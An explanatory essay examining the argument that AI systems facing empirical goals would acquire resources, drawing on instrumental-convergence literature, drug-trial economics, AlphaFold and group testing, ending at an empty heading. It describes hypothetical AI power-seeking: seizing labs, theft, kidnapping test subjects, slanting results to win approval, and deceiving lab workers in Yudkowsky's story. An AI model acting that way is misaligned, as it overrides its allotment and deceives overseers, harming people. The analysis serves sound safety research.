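# Does the need for experiments push problem solvers toward acquiring resources?

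## What is the argument from experiments to resource acquisition?

Proving a theorem requires, in principle, only time to think, but finding a drug that works against a cancer also requires cells to test it on, then animals, then patients, and people who know how to handle all of these. However well someone thinks, they will eventually have to wait for test results before they can make more progress on the drug.

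Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI draw on this difference, mostly through their choice of examples. They worry that an AI system given a hard laboratory problem would have to acquire laboratories, money and human help to solve it, whether or not anyone meant it to have them. The system would need no greed or malice to do this, because gathering resources would be part of solving the problem.

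A problem solver here is any agent, human or AI, that chooses actions to reach a goal. Its goal is empirical if nobody can reach it without new observations of the world. Resources are whatever experiments require, including instruments, materials, money, computing power, skilled people, and permission, since a clinical trial can't proceed without approval. A solver's allotment is the share of these resources that someone has granted it for its task. The experimental bottleneck is the limit that the speed and cost of experiments place on discovery, as opposed to the limit set by how well people or machines think.

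### The five steps

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Some goals need observations that no one has yet made.
2. Those observations cost instruments, materials, skill, time and permission.
3. The solver's allotment falls short of that cost.
4. Acquiring more resources serves the goal better than thinking harder, using the allotment better, asking for more, or stopping.
5. The solver wants the goal strongly enough to act on that.

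If all five hold, the solver sets about acquiring resources.

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI system for a compound that kills a certain kind of tumour cell. There are a million candidates. The company gives the system one year and one robot, which can test 25,000 compounds in that time.

No one has tried these compounds on these cells, so the answer is in no library, and step 1 looks safe. But a missing observation is not always worth making. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the usual measure in a footnote: the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision with it, minus the expected value of the best decision without it. For an action *a*, a test result *o* and a utility *U* (a number for how good the outcome is), that comes to

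value of the test = E[ max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*, *o*) ] − max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*)

where the outer average runs over the results that the test might give. A test whose result would change no decision has a value of zero. Step 1 therefore has force where the system would do one thing if the cells died and another if they lived.

The tests illustrate step 2 because they use up robot time, cells, reagents and technicians' labour. Part of what technicians know is tacit knowledge, skill that they can't fully put into words and that others learn by practice or contact, so the system can't acquire it just by reading. Promising compounds are then tested in animals and patients, which means the system has to deal with ethics committees and regulators.

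At 25,000 compounds a year, testing all one million would take forty years, and the company has allowed only one year. The company is partly responsible for this shortfall in step 3. If it had supplied forty robots, they could have tested every compound in time, and the argument would have stopped at this step.

Step 4 holds only if getting hold of more robots is better than every alternative the system has. If it could rule out 97.5 percent of the candidates by thought alone, without losing the good ones, 25,000 would remain and one robot would be enough. It could test compounds in mixtures and split up only the mixtures that work. It could also ask the company for more robots, or report that a year is too short. But thinking and testing may make each other more valuable, in which case a system with better ideas would have more use for robots.

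Even then, the comparison has no effect unless the system acts on it. In step 5, "wants" means only that the system picks actions by how well they serve the goal, and that the goal outweighs anything else that affects its choices, such as an instruction to stay within budget. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that a means would help an agent achieve its goal (Goal Realization) from the claim that the agent will pursue that means (Goal Pursuit). The move from step 4 to step 5 is likewise a move from the first claim to the second.

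### Using, receiving, requesting, trading and taking

Resource acquisition means gaining control of resources beyond those allotted, by trade, persuasion or taking. Much ordinary laboratory work falls outside that definition, and people can easily go from "the solver needs a microscope" to "the solver will seize a microscope" without noticing the steps they have skipped.

| Way of coming by resources | Example in a laboratory | Resource acquisition? |
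|---|---|---|
| Using | The solver runs its own incubator at night as well as by day. | No |
| Receiving | The head of the laboratory doubles the solver's supply of mice, unprompted. | No, the allotment has grown |
| Requesting | The solver asks for a week on the electron microscope and manages without it if the answer is no. | No |
| Trading | The solver analyses another group's data in return for that group's rare cell line. | Yes |
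| Taking | The solver logs in to another group's robot without leave and runs its own samples. | Yes |

Persuading an owner to provide resources counts as requesting if the owner can refuse and has an honest account of what the resources are for, because the owner still makes the decision. If a solver slants its preliminary results to get a yes, it has more or less made the decision itself, and that counts as acquisition. Spending a granted budget on reagents is use, because the money was there for that, but earning extra money to buy what the budget won't cover is acquisition.

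*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a team that wants an AI system to plan the search for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computing power and search widely through possible remedies. It might disapprove of a plan to multiply robotic laboratories, which would run fast and efficient experiments but do great harm to the biosphere. Most readers will share both reactions. But the plans differ in how they obtain resources, how much damage they do, and whether they involve experiments at all, so the example alone doesn't show which difference explains the reactions.

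### Where the general thesis comes from

Step 4 draws on an older and broader idea called instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it helps to reach another goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, including resource acquisition.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and use resources efficiently. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he listed the resources as space, time, free energy and matter. He said that having more of these helps with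 almost any goal, and that a system has no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) uses the running example of a robot that only wants to win at chess. Omohundro explains that the robot would use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, then discusses breaking into computers and robbing banks. His list of ways a system might get what others own includes trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder, but not asking. He treats efficiency under a separate heading, since a better search algorithm takes a one-time investment and benefits the robot for as long as it runs. Omohundro thus already distinguishes using resources from acquiring them, though he expects a system to do both.

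Bostrom kept the underlying idea but objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, for example, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. He argued that some instrumental values would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He counted acquiring resources among these values because an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into computers, backups or defences, which are useful for nearly any goal. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space would have reasons to gather material from outside it, which it could use to make better plans for the region and to guard it.

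He also said that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot get them easily, cannot turn raw matter into anything useful, or has rivals of similar power. Others have since modeled the thesis formally or argued against it, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) surveys this work.

### What experiments add

The general thesis about resource acquisition requires only that resources help. Omohundro's robot, for example, can play chess without robbing a bank, but it plays somewhat better with the money. The argument from experiments rests on a stronger premise, that some resources are necessary to achieve an empirical goal.

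Let *p*(*R*) be the chance that the solver reaches its goal with resources *R*, if it uses them as well as it can. For instrumental convergence, it is enough that *p*(*R*) tends to rise with *R*. The experimental argument differs by adding a threshold, *R*\*, which is the least resources that would allow a sufficient set of observations. Below *R*\*, *p*(*R*) is zero or close to it. The threshold depends on the solver as well as on the world, because good thinking lowers it. In the tumour case, it fell from a million tests to 25,000 if the system could discard enough candidates beforehand. The argument requires that thinking never lowers the threshold as far as the solver's allotment.

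In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) come close to this premise with a mathematical model in which resources have positive value as long as the agent's best strategy includes an action it can take only with them. They also cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers and search through proofs more efficiently. So the general thesis covers theorem provers too, and "only time to think" has to allow for the computer that does the thinking. But the whole Earth is hardly a precondition for Minsky's machine, because it would only speed up the search, and the machine might find a proof with far less.

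Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a superintelligent system tasked with curing cancer and points out that this goal doesn't rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people as test subjects. Thorstad quotes a harsher version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Within hours, the system has read the entire biomedical literature and thought up millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given tumours to every living human being, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. The system finishes thinking almost at once, so experiments are the bottleneck, and human bodies are the scarce resource they require.

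Both scenarios show the danger of a badly specified goal. A better specification would forbid the kidnapping, but the problem solver would still need test subjects. The experimental argument is specifically about this remaining need.

The stronger premise also supports a narrower conclusion. Omohundro and Bostrom describe a drive to acquire resources with no obvious point at which the agent has enough, whereas a threshold is a definite amount. A system that has one robot and needs forty has a reason to get thirty-nine more, but so far no reason to get more than forty.

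### Why it matters for systems of limited ambition

One hope for safe AI is that systems could complete difficult tasks without trying too hard. Taylor and colleagues use the term "mild optimization" for the research problem of designing a system that stops once it has achieved its goal pretty well, instead of continuing to pursue the best possible score. Soares mentions a similar idea, "limited optimization", as a promising avenue.

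When resources are merely helpful, a mild system does only slightly worse without more of them, as when the chess robot keeps to its allotment and loses a few more games. But when a cancer drug can't be developed without a certain level of resources, a system modest enough to stay below that threshold produces no drug at all. If the argument is sound, whoever wants the drug must either supply the laboratories or accept a system ambitious enough to acquire them.

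Existing proposals for mildness face this problem in different ways. A satisficing system accepts any plan whose chance of success is high enough. Taylor and colleagues describe one told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9 percent reliability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan. A quantilizer, an idea of Taylor's, picks at random from, say, the top 1 percent of its possible actions, ranked by their chance of success, in the hope that a random pick will be less extreme than the best one. But if every plan that produces a working drug includes getting more laboratories, the quantilizer will either pick one of those plans or fail to produce the drug.

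A system may keep acquiring resources even if its goal has a clear end. Bostrom considers an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, yet the agent keeps checking and acquiring resources for more checks, as long as acquiring them sacrifices nothing it values and no other action has a higher expected utility. Retesting is also ordinary in medicine, where one more trial of a cancer drug nearly always teaches doctors something. So the threshold *R*\* is a definite amount only if someone has fixed how much evidence is enough, as drug regulators do for human companies. A system of limited ambition would need a similar standard and an allotment of resources large enough to meet it.

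## How much of discovery waits on experiment?

Step 1 of the argument, that some goals need observations no one has yet made, holds far more often in some fields than in others. Mathematicians can settle a question without observing anything, but particle physicists and drug developers usually need observations.

### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely enough that a computer can check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted the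 whole proof.

Alpöge also tried to produce a version of the proof for human readers. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". But the checking programs work even if no one can follow the proof.

On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. A bounded linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way and never stretches lengths by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such rule on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with well-behaved lengths and angles) must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed a rule that doesn't. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant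 subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof that passed three checking programs. The auditors also traced the definitions to make sure the programs had checked a statement about Hilbert spaces, because mathematicians already had counterexamples for the broader class of Banach spaces. A checking program can't catch a correct proof of the wrong statement, so someone has to compare the statement with the original question, which takes careful reading but no laboratory.

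Both problems could be solved by reasoning alone because the definitions and axioms contain everything that bears on the answer. Checking is also quick, so a system can try an idea, find the mistake and try again many times while a biologist waits for one dish of cells to grow. Mathematics does use computing power, which is a resource. Minsky imagined his machine consuming the Earth to get enough of it to prove this hypothesis, but an AI company's data centres were enough.

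### Particle physics

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on what powerful AI could do for the world, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives particle physics as his example of a field that lacks data. Physicists have thought of many theories, but particle accelerators have produced too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

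Bayes' rule shows why more thinking doesn't help much here. For two theories *T*₁ and *T*₂ and some data *D*,

P(*T*₁ | *D*) / P(*T*₂ | *D*) = [ P(*D* | *T*₁) / P(*D* | *T*₂) ] × [ P(*T*₁) / P(*T*₂) ]

If the two theories make the same predictions for every collision that existing accelerators can produce, the first ratio on the right is 1, and data from those collisions don't change the odds. A clever physicist might still notice that one theory contradicts itself, or find an old measurement on which the two disagree. Once those options run out, only a new kind of observation will change the odds.

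New observations in particle physics are slow and expensive. Theorists proposed the Higgs particle in 1964, but physicists didn't detect it until 2012, using an accelerator that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had built in a 27-kilometre ring. In 2025 CERN estimated that a successor about 91 kilometres round would cost roughly 15 billion Swiss francs and produce its first collisions in the 2040s. Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are about as secure in this field as in any other.

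### Drug development

Drug developers have to wait for living things. Amodei, who worked as a biologist before he moved to AI, notes that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human experiments years. Human trials come in three phases:

| Phase | People | Main question | Usual length | Drugs that move on | Average cost of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% | $1.4 million to $6.6 million |
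| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% | $7 million to $20 million |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat the alternative, and is it safe at scale? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% | $11.5 million to $53 million |

The cost figures are estimates prepared for the US health department, based on trials from 2004 to 2012. They vary by disease and would be higher in today's money. The other figures come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

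At these rates, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites a much larger total of up to $2.6 billion and 15 years to develop a drug. The dollar figure is far above the cost of three trials mainly because it includes the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years before any sales.

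AI hasn't removed this wait. As of autumn 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the decision date. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug after assessing more than 13,000 compounds with a mixture of physics simulation and machine learning, though its head of research objects to calling it an AI drug. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, so the FDA's decision will come about seven years later.

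Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a scarring of the lungs), has a stronger claim to the label. Generative AI suggested both the molecule and the protein it blocks. In a twelve-week phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on a placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in its phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. The trial will treat about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year each, and the main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry. An asthma antibody that Generate Biomedicines optimised with AI is also in phase 3, in two trials of 786 people each, with results due around the end of 2028.

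Better design may improve the odds of success. Bilodeau reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, but the advantage might not last into later phases. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug got no further than an early trial.

More money could shorten part of rentosertib's three-year wait. If Insilico opened another fifty centres, it would probably find its 320 patients sooner, but each patient would still need a year of treatment. Experiments aren't always delayed by a shortage of resources, and when they aren't, the delay gives a solver no reason to acquire laboratories.

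Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so companies need huge trials to measure the benefit. The usual rule of thumb for comparing two groups supports him:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

Here δ is the average benefit of the drug and σ is how much patients vary regardless of the drug. The 16 comes from the conventional standard of a 5 percent false alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. If a drug has twice the benefit, its trial needs a quarter as many patients. Amodei points to the Covid mRNA vaccines, which worked very well and were approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been possible.

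Better molecules reduce the number of patients needed to prove a benefit, but they do much less to reduce the number needed to look for rare harms. In the two main trials of Takeda's drug zasocitinib, about 70 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after sixteen weeks, against about 12 percent on a placebo. With a gap that wide, a dozen patients in each group would usually be enough to show that the drug works, but Takeda has results from nearly 3,000. Safety is a large part of the reason companies test so many people. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand, a company has to give the drug to about 3,000 people.

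### Amodei's five limits

Amodei asks what would still hold back an AI system that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and ran as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five limits and calls the list a guess.

The speed of the outside world limits drug trials. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If a cancer project needs ten rounds of animal experiments in sequence, at three months a round, the experiments will take two and a half years whether the project has one laboratory or a thousand. Amodei concludes that a project like curing cancer may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce.

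The particle physicists' problem is a lack of data. This is the limit most clearly tied to resources, because a bigger accelerator would supply that data.

Intrinsic complexity means that some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Amodei's example is the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects such as stars will move under each other's gravity. In a chaotic system, a small starting error ε grows roughly as ε × e^(λ*t*), where λ is a constant and *t* is time. If the error grows tenfold every week, each thousandfold improvement in measuring the starting positions adds only three weeks of useful forecast. Better instruments and faster computers help, but the gains are so small that a solver would soon do better to put its effort elsewhere.

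Constraints from humans include laws on clinical trials, the behaviour of governments and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei gives nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that worked but had much less impact than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. He adds that an AI with good values wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get round such constraints. Unlike the other limits, a system could sometimes get past this one by force or deceit. Russell's imagined system, which gives everyone tumours so that it can test its compounds quickly, ignores a human constraint, but the tumours don't respond to treatment any faster.

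Physical laws are the hardest limit. Nothing travels faster than light, jam stirred into a pudding cannot be stirred back out, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. A solver cannot remove these limits by acquiring more resources, although it could buy more chips.

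The list therefore supports step 2 much less than its length suggests. All five limits can slow discovery, but a shortage of data is the only one that more equipment reliably relieves. More equipment also relieves the limit on speed when experiments can run in parallel, and money or persuasion can sometimes overcome human constraints. Even if AI hits a bottleneck in the laboratory, more laboratories might not clear it.

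Amodei also expects some of these limits to loosen over time. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. He guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments and new hardware need a certain number of rounds, and each round takes time. No one has ever put as much intellectual effort into speeding up experiments as powerful AI could, so nobody knows how many of today's delays would remain.

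### AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank

Some problems fall between mathematics and medicine, and the best known is predicting protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. To find this shape by experiment, researchers often grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays through it and infer the shape from how the rays scatter. This can take months or years for one protein. Since 1971 researchers have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

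AlphaFold 2, which the AI company DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. It first collects similar sequences from other organisms. Two positions in the chain that tend to change together across species often touch in the folded protein, so such pairs give clues to its shape. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then uses these clues to predict the position of each atom. DeepMind trained the network in about eleven days on 128 processor cores. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle for what AI can do in biology, since it did much better than decades of carefully designed physics modelling.

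The computing was quick because other people had already done the laboratory work. DeepMind trained the network on structures that the Protein Data Bank had released by April 2018, when it held about 140,000. The archive's American operators have estimated that replacing a structure would cost around $100,000. At that rate, replacing all of them would cost about $14 billion. This figure is rough, and it may overstate what AlphaFold needed, because many entries are near copies of each other. Even so, the experiments cost far more than eleven days of computing on 128 cores.

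DeepMind also needed experiments to find out whether it had succeeded. Every two years, the organisers of the CASP contest collect protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. They ask competitors to predict the structures, then compare the predictions with the experimental results. This comparison checked AlphaFold's predictions, as Lean would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a laboratory first had to determine the structure of each test protein.

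It's not obvious whether step 1 holds in this case. A protein's sequence and the laws of physics mostly determine how it folds, so a solver with unlimited computing power might have worked out the shapes without crystallizing any proteins. The solvers that existed in 2020 needed the old experiments because they had neither that much computing power nor good enough approximations to do without it. Whether a goal is empirical can therefore depend on the solver as well as on the goal.

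Finding a protein's shape often didn't require new experiments. DeepMind and its partners have since published more than 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as laboratories have solved. The predictions vary in quality, and developing a working drug takes much more than knowing a protein's shape, but biologists can now look up a shape that might once have taken years to find.

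DeepMind did all this without acquiring a laboratory, because the archive was free and anyone could download the results of perhaps $14 billion of experiments. A solver can therefore depend on enormous resources without having any reason to control them. The system in the tumour example, for instance, might need only its one robot if other groups had already tested many similar compounds on similar cells and published the results.

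### Discoveries that could have come sooner

Some evidence suggests that even laboratory science is limited more by ideas than by equipment. Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year and that these few discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He gives four reasons for thinking that a larger supply of talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. The same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long searches. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Successful projects have often been scrappy efforts or afterthoughts without massive funding. Some discoveries also seem to have come years later than they could have.

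His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that researchers adapted from the bacterial immune system. He says biologists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing.

In 1987 Japanese researchers reported odd repeated sequences in the DNA of a bacterium and didn't know what they were for. Around 2003 the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and he suggested that they were part of an immune system. He made the connection by comparing sequences that were already in databases, so a better-read or faster thinker could have made it earlier. Journals rejected his paper, and it didn't appear until 2005.

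But he could only compare sequences that someone had already read, and laboratories had read very few viral and bacterial genomes by 1987. In 2007, scientists at the food company Danisco exposed yoghurt bacteria to viruses and showed that the bacteria became immune by adding pieces of viral DNA. In 2011, a team led by Emmanuelle Charpentier found an RNA molecule that the editing tool needs, and in 2012 she, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed in a test tube that they could direct the system to cut DNA where they chose. Someone cleverer might have saved several of those 25 years, but it's hard to see how they could have saved all of them without running the experiments sooner.

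The repeated success of a few researchers is also ambiguous. Someone who makes one great discovery usually gets more money, better equipment and stronger students, which would make a second discovery more likely even if skill played no part. To separate the effect of skill from that of resources, we would need to know how equally skilled researchers fared without the extra support, and Amodei has no such comparison.

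People write histories of the scrappy projects that worked. Thousands of other cheap projects fail without anyone noticing, so a list of famous successes doesn't tell us how likely a cheap project is to succeed. Cheap projects also rely on expensive work done elsewhere. Amodei's own list of major discoveries includes genome sequencing, which owes a great deal to the publicly funded Human Genome Project, which cost about $3 billion.

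Most of the other items on the list are laboratory techniques, such as new kinds of microscope, a method for making neurons fire with light, and CRISPR itself. These are good ideas, valuable because they let people run experiments that were impossible before. Amodei quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought that techniques probably do the most to move science forward, followed by discoveries and then ideas. The AI that Amodei imagines speeding up biology also needs laboratories at every stage, because it designs experiments and runs them by controlling robots or telling people what to do.

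His evidence counts more against step 3, the claim that the solver's allotment is too small for the task. If small groups on ordinary grants can make discoveries of this size, solving a problem may often take only modest resources, and one laboratory might be enough for a system with good ideas. That is more plausible for a new technique like CRISPR than for a drug, which also has to go through trials with hundreds or thousands of patients.

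## Can better thinking replace experiments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a good enough reasoner could learn far more from the same observations than any human scientist does. He argued for this in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average IQ is 140. One day people notice that every second, one star gets either brighter or dimmer. Each change carries one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. After about seven weeks they have four million bits, which turn out to be one frame of a film from another universe. A new frame arrives every ten years, and by the third they have a decent theory of how things move in that universe.

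Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching webcam footage of a falling apple would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still consider Newton's theory more likely, but it would take Einstein's seriously.

Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of evidence can rule out only so much. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so *n* bits can single out one hypothesis from at most 2ⁿ equally likely ones. This limit is so high that four million bits could tell apart all the theories that fit into a half-megabyte text file, if every bit helped. He also accepts that many bits don't help, because they repeat earlier ones or are irrelevant to the question.

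At the end of the story, the humans break out into the other universe. They read its physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the people who ran them did. They work out its equivalent of protein folding through about a century of thought and simulation. But they have no hands there, so they send hidden orders to laboratories and trick someone into mixing the vials that arrive by post, for the equivalent of a million dollars in hacked money. Better thinking replaces nearly all of their experiments, but they still use theft and deceit to get laboratory work done.

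### Fewer tests and faster tests

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more practical case in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page called *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They begin by admitting that fast thinkers have to wait for results. Their comparison is a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which makes it only 2.5 times as fast. In general,

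speed-up of the whole = 1 / [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

where *f* is the share of the time that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Even with an infinitely fast car, the trip would take an hour. If half of a research project is thinking and half is waiting for cells to grow, infinitely fast thought only doubles its speed.

The formula assumes that the researcher runs the same experiments as before, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a clever one would. They list several alternatives:

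- It can reread old data that already contain the answer, or run a simulation.
- It can find a faster test that is about as reliable.
- It can run many quick but less reliable tests in parallel.
- It can combine several tests and untangle the results afterwards.
- It can build apparatus that does the experiments faster, such as a bacterium whose genes let it make every drug on the list.
- It can build something that works under all of its best guesses, and skip the test.

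People already adjust in this way when experiments are expensive. According to the supplement, programmers release software that doesn't quite work and fix it afterwards, while the designers of a space probe check everything before launch and pack in as many instruments as they can.

### One active compound in a thousand

It's easy to calculate how much combining tests can save. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain kind of cell. A technician who tests them one at a time may need 999 tests, because if the first 999 compounds don't kill the cells, the last one must.

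A cleverer technician numbers the compounds from 0 to 999 and writes each number in binary, as a string of ten 0s and 1s. She then makes ten mixtures. The first contains every compound with a 1 in first place, the second every compound with a 1 in second place, and so on. She writes down 1 if a mixture kills the cells and 0 if it doesn't. Her ten results, in order, are the active compound's number in binary. Ten tests are enough because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and nine would not be, because 2⁹ is only 512. She can also run all ten on the same day, since no mixture depends on the result of another.

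Each of these tests yields almost exactly one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013) proves that error-free pooled tests can approach this rate even with many active compounds, as long as their share of the total approaches zero as the total grows and the experimenter can choose each test after seeing the last result.

Real tests make mistakes. If each result is wrong 10 percent of the time, the information it carries is at most

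1 − *H*(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, where *H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

*H*(ρ) measures the uncertainty that an error rate of ρ creates. *Group Testing* (2019) takes this ceiling from the theory of noisy communication lines, since the technician is in effect receiving a message over a bad line. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) gives the matching minimum for the average number of tests, for methods that almost always find the right answer. In this case it comes to

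log₂(1,000) / 0.53 ≈ 19 tests

The technician would probably need a few more tests in practice. Each time her leading candidate kills cells when tested alone, the odds in its favour rise ninefold. Her approach is still far better than testing each compound once, which would produce about 100 false hits.

Background knowledge reduces the number of tests further. If earlier research gives one compound a 50 percent chance of being the active one and the other 999 share the rest equally, about six bits of uncertainty remain, so she could finish in about six error-free tests on average. She could skip testing only if she were already certain, and that certainty would have to come from earlier observations, perhaps of similar compounds.

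Her mixtures could give misleading results. Each contains about 500 compounds, so the active one might be too dilute to kill anything, and harmless compounds might be deadly together. Smaller mixtures are safer, and they would be enough for the system in the tumour example, which has a million compounds and can run 25,000 tests. Suppose that 100 of the compounds work. The system could test 20,000 mixtures of 50 compounds each. At most 100 mixtures would kill the cells, and testing their members singly would take at most another 5,000 tests, making at most 25,000 in total. If mixing 50 compounds neither hides active ones nor makes harmless ones deadly, and the tests make no errors, the system can finish within its allotment and has no reason to acquire a second robot.

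### Theories that fit the same observations

Thinking can't do much when two hypotheses predict the same results for everything anyone has observed, as in particle physics. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the computational physicist who writes as titotal made a similar objection to the story of the apple.

The frames show an apple speeding up as it falls, but not why. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert the same pull on everything. To reach Newton's theory that masses attract each other, the reasoner would have to imagine a gigantic mass somewhere below the picture. A second apple would count against the theory, because the two would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder.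 Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in 1798, using lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A longer film of the apple couldn't replace his equipment, because after 2,000 frames the next one contains almost nothing new.

The spaceship example is hard to rebut because Einstein built general relativity on the same idea, that someone in a small closed room can't tell whether the room is resting on a planet or accelerating through space. If no measurement inside the room can reveal the difference, the person can't work it out by thinking about those measurements.

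Defenders of the story can point out that Yudkowsky only said the reasoner would consider general relativity. titotal takes him to mean that it would think the theory fairly likely, because merely producing the equations would mean little when a monkey with a typewriter could do the same. On the weaker reading, Yudkowsky may well be right, but then the example does little to show that thinking can replace experiments. A drug developer who can list a million candidate compounds in an afternoon still has to test them to find out which one works.

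A better reply is that a reasoner can choose between theories by simplicity when the data fit more than one. In the mathematical ideal that Yudkowsky has in mind, each extra bit in a theory's shortest description halves its starting probability, so a theory ten bits longer starts at a disadvantage of about a thousand to one. Einstein's equations are short once someone has the mathematics, and they might compete with Newton's. But "everything in the picture accelerates downwards at the same rate" is shorter than either and fits the frames just as well. To illustrate this, titotal opens the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass and invites readers to work out how an AI might deduce relativity from them, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

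As titotal admits, a real AI system would have the internet as well as a webcam, so it could look up general relativity. It would then be relying on observations that other people had made. Where nobody has made the relevant observation, thinking may not be enough. Suppose that two new compounds differ by one atom, and everything known about chemistry gives them the same chance of killing a tumour cell. More thought might reveal an overlooked reason to prefer one of them. If there is no such reason, the system should still give each compound a 50 percent chance of being the better one after a thousand years of thinking, though it could have found the answer in a week by running one good test.

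### AI systems in invented worlds

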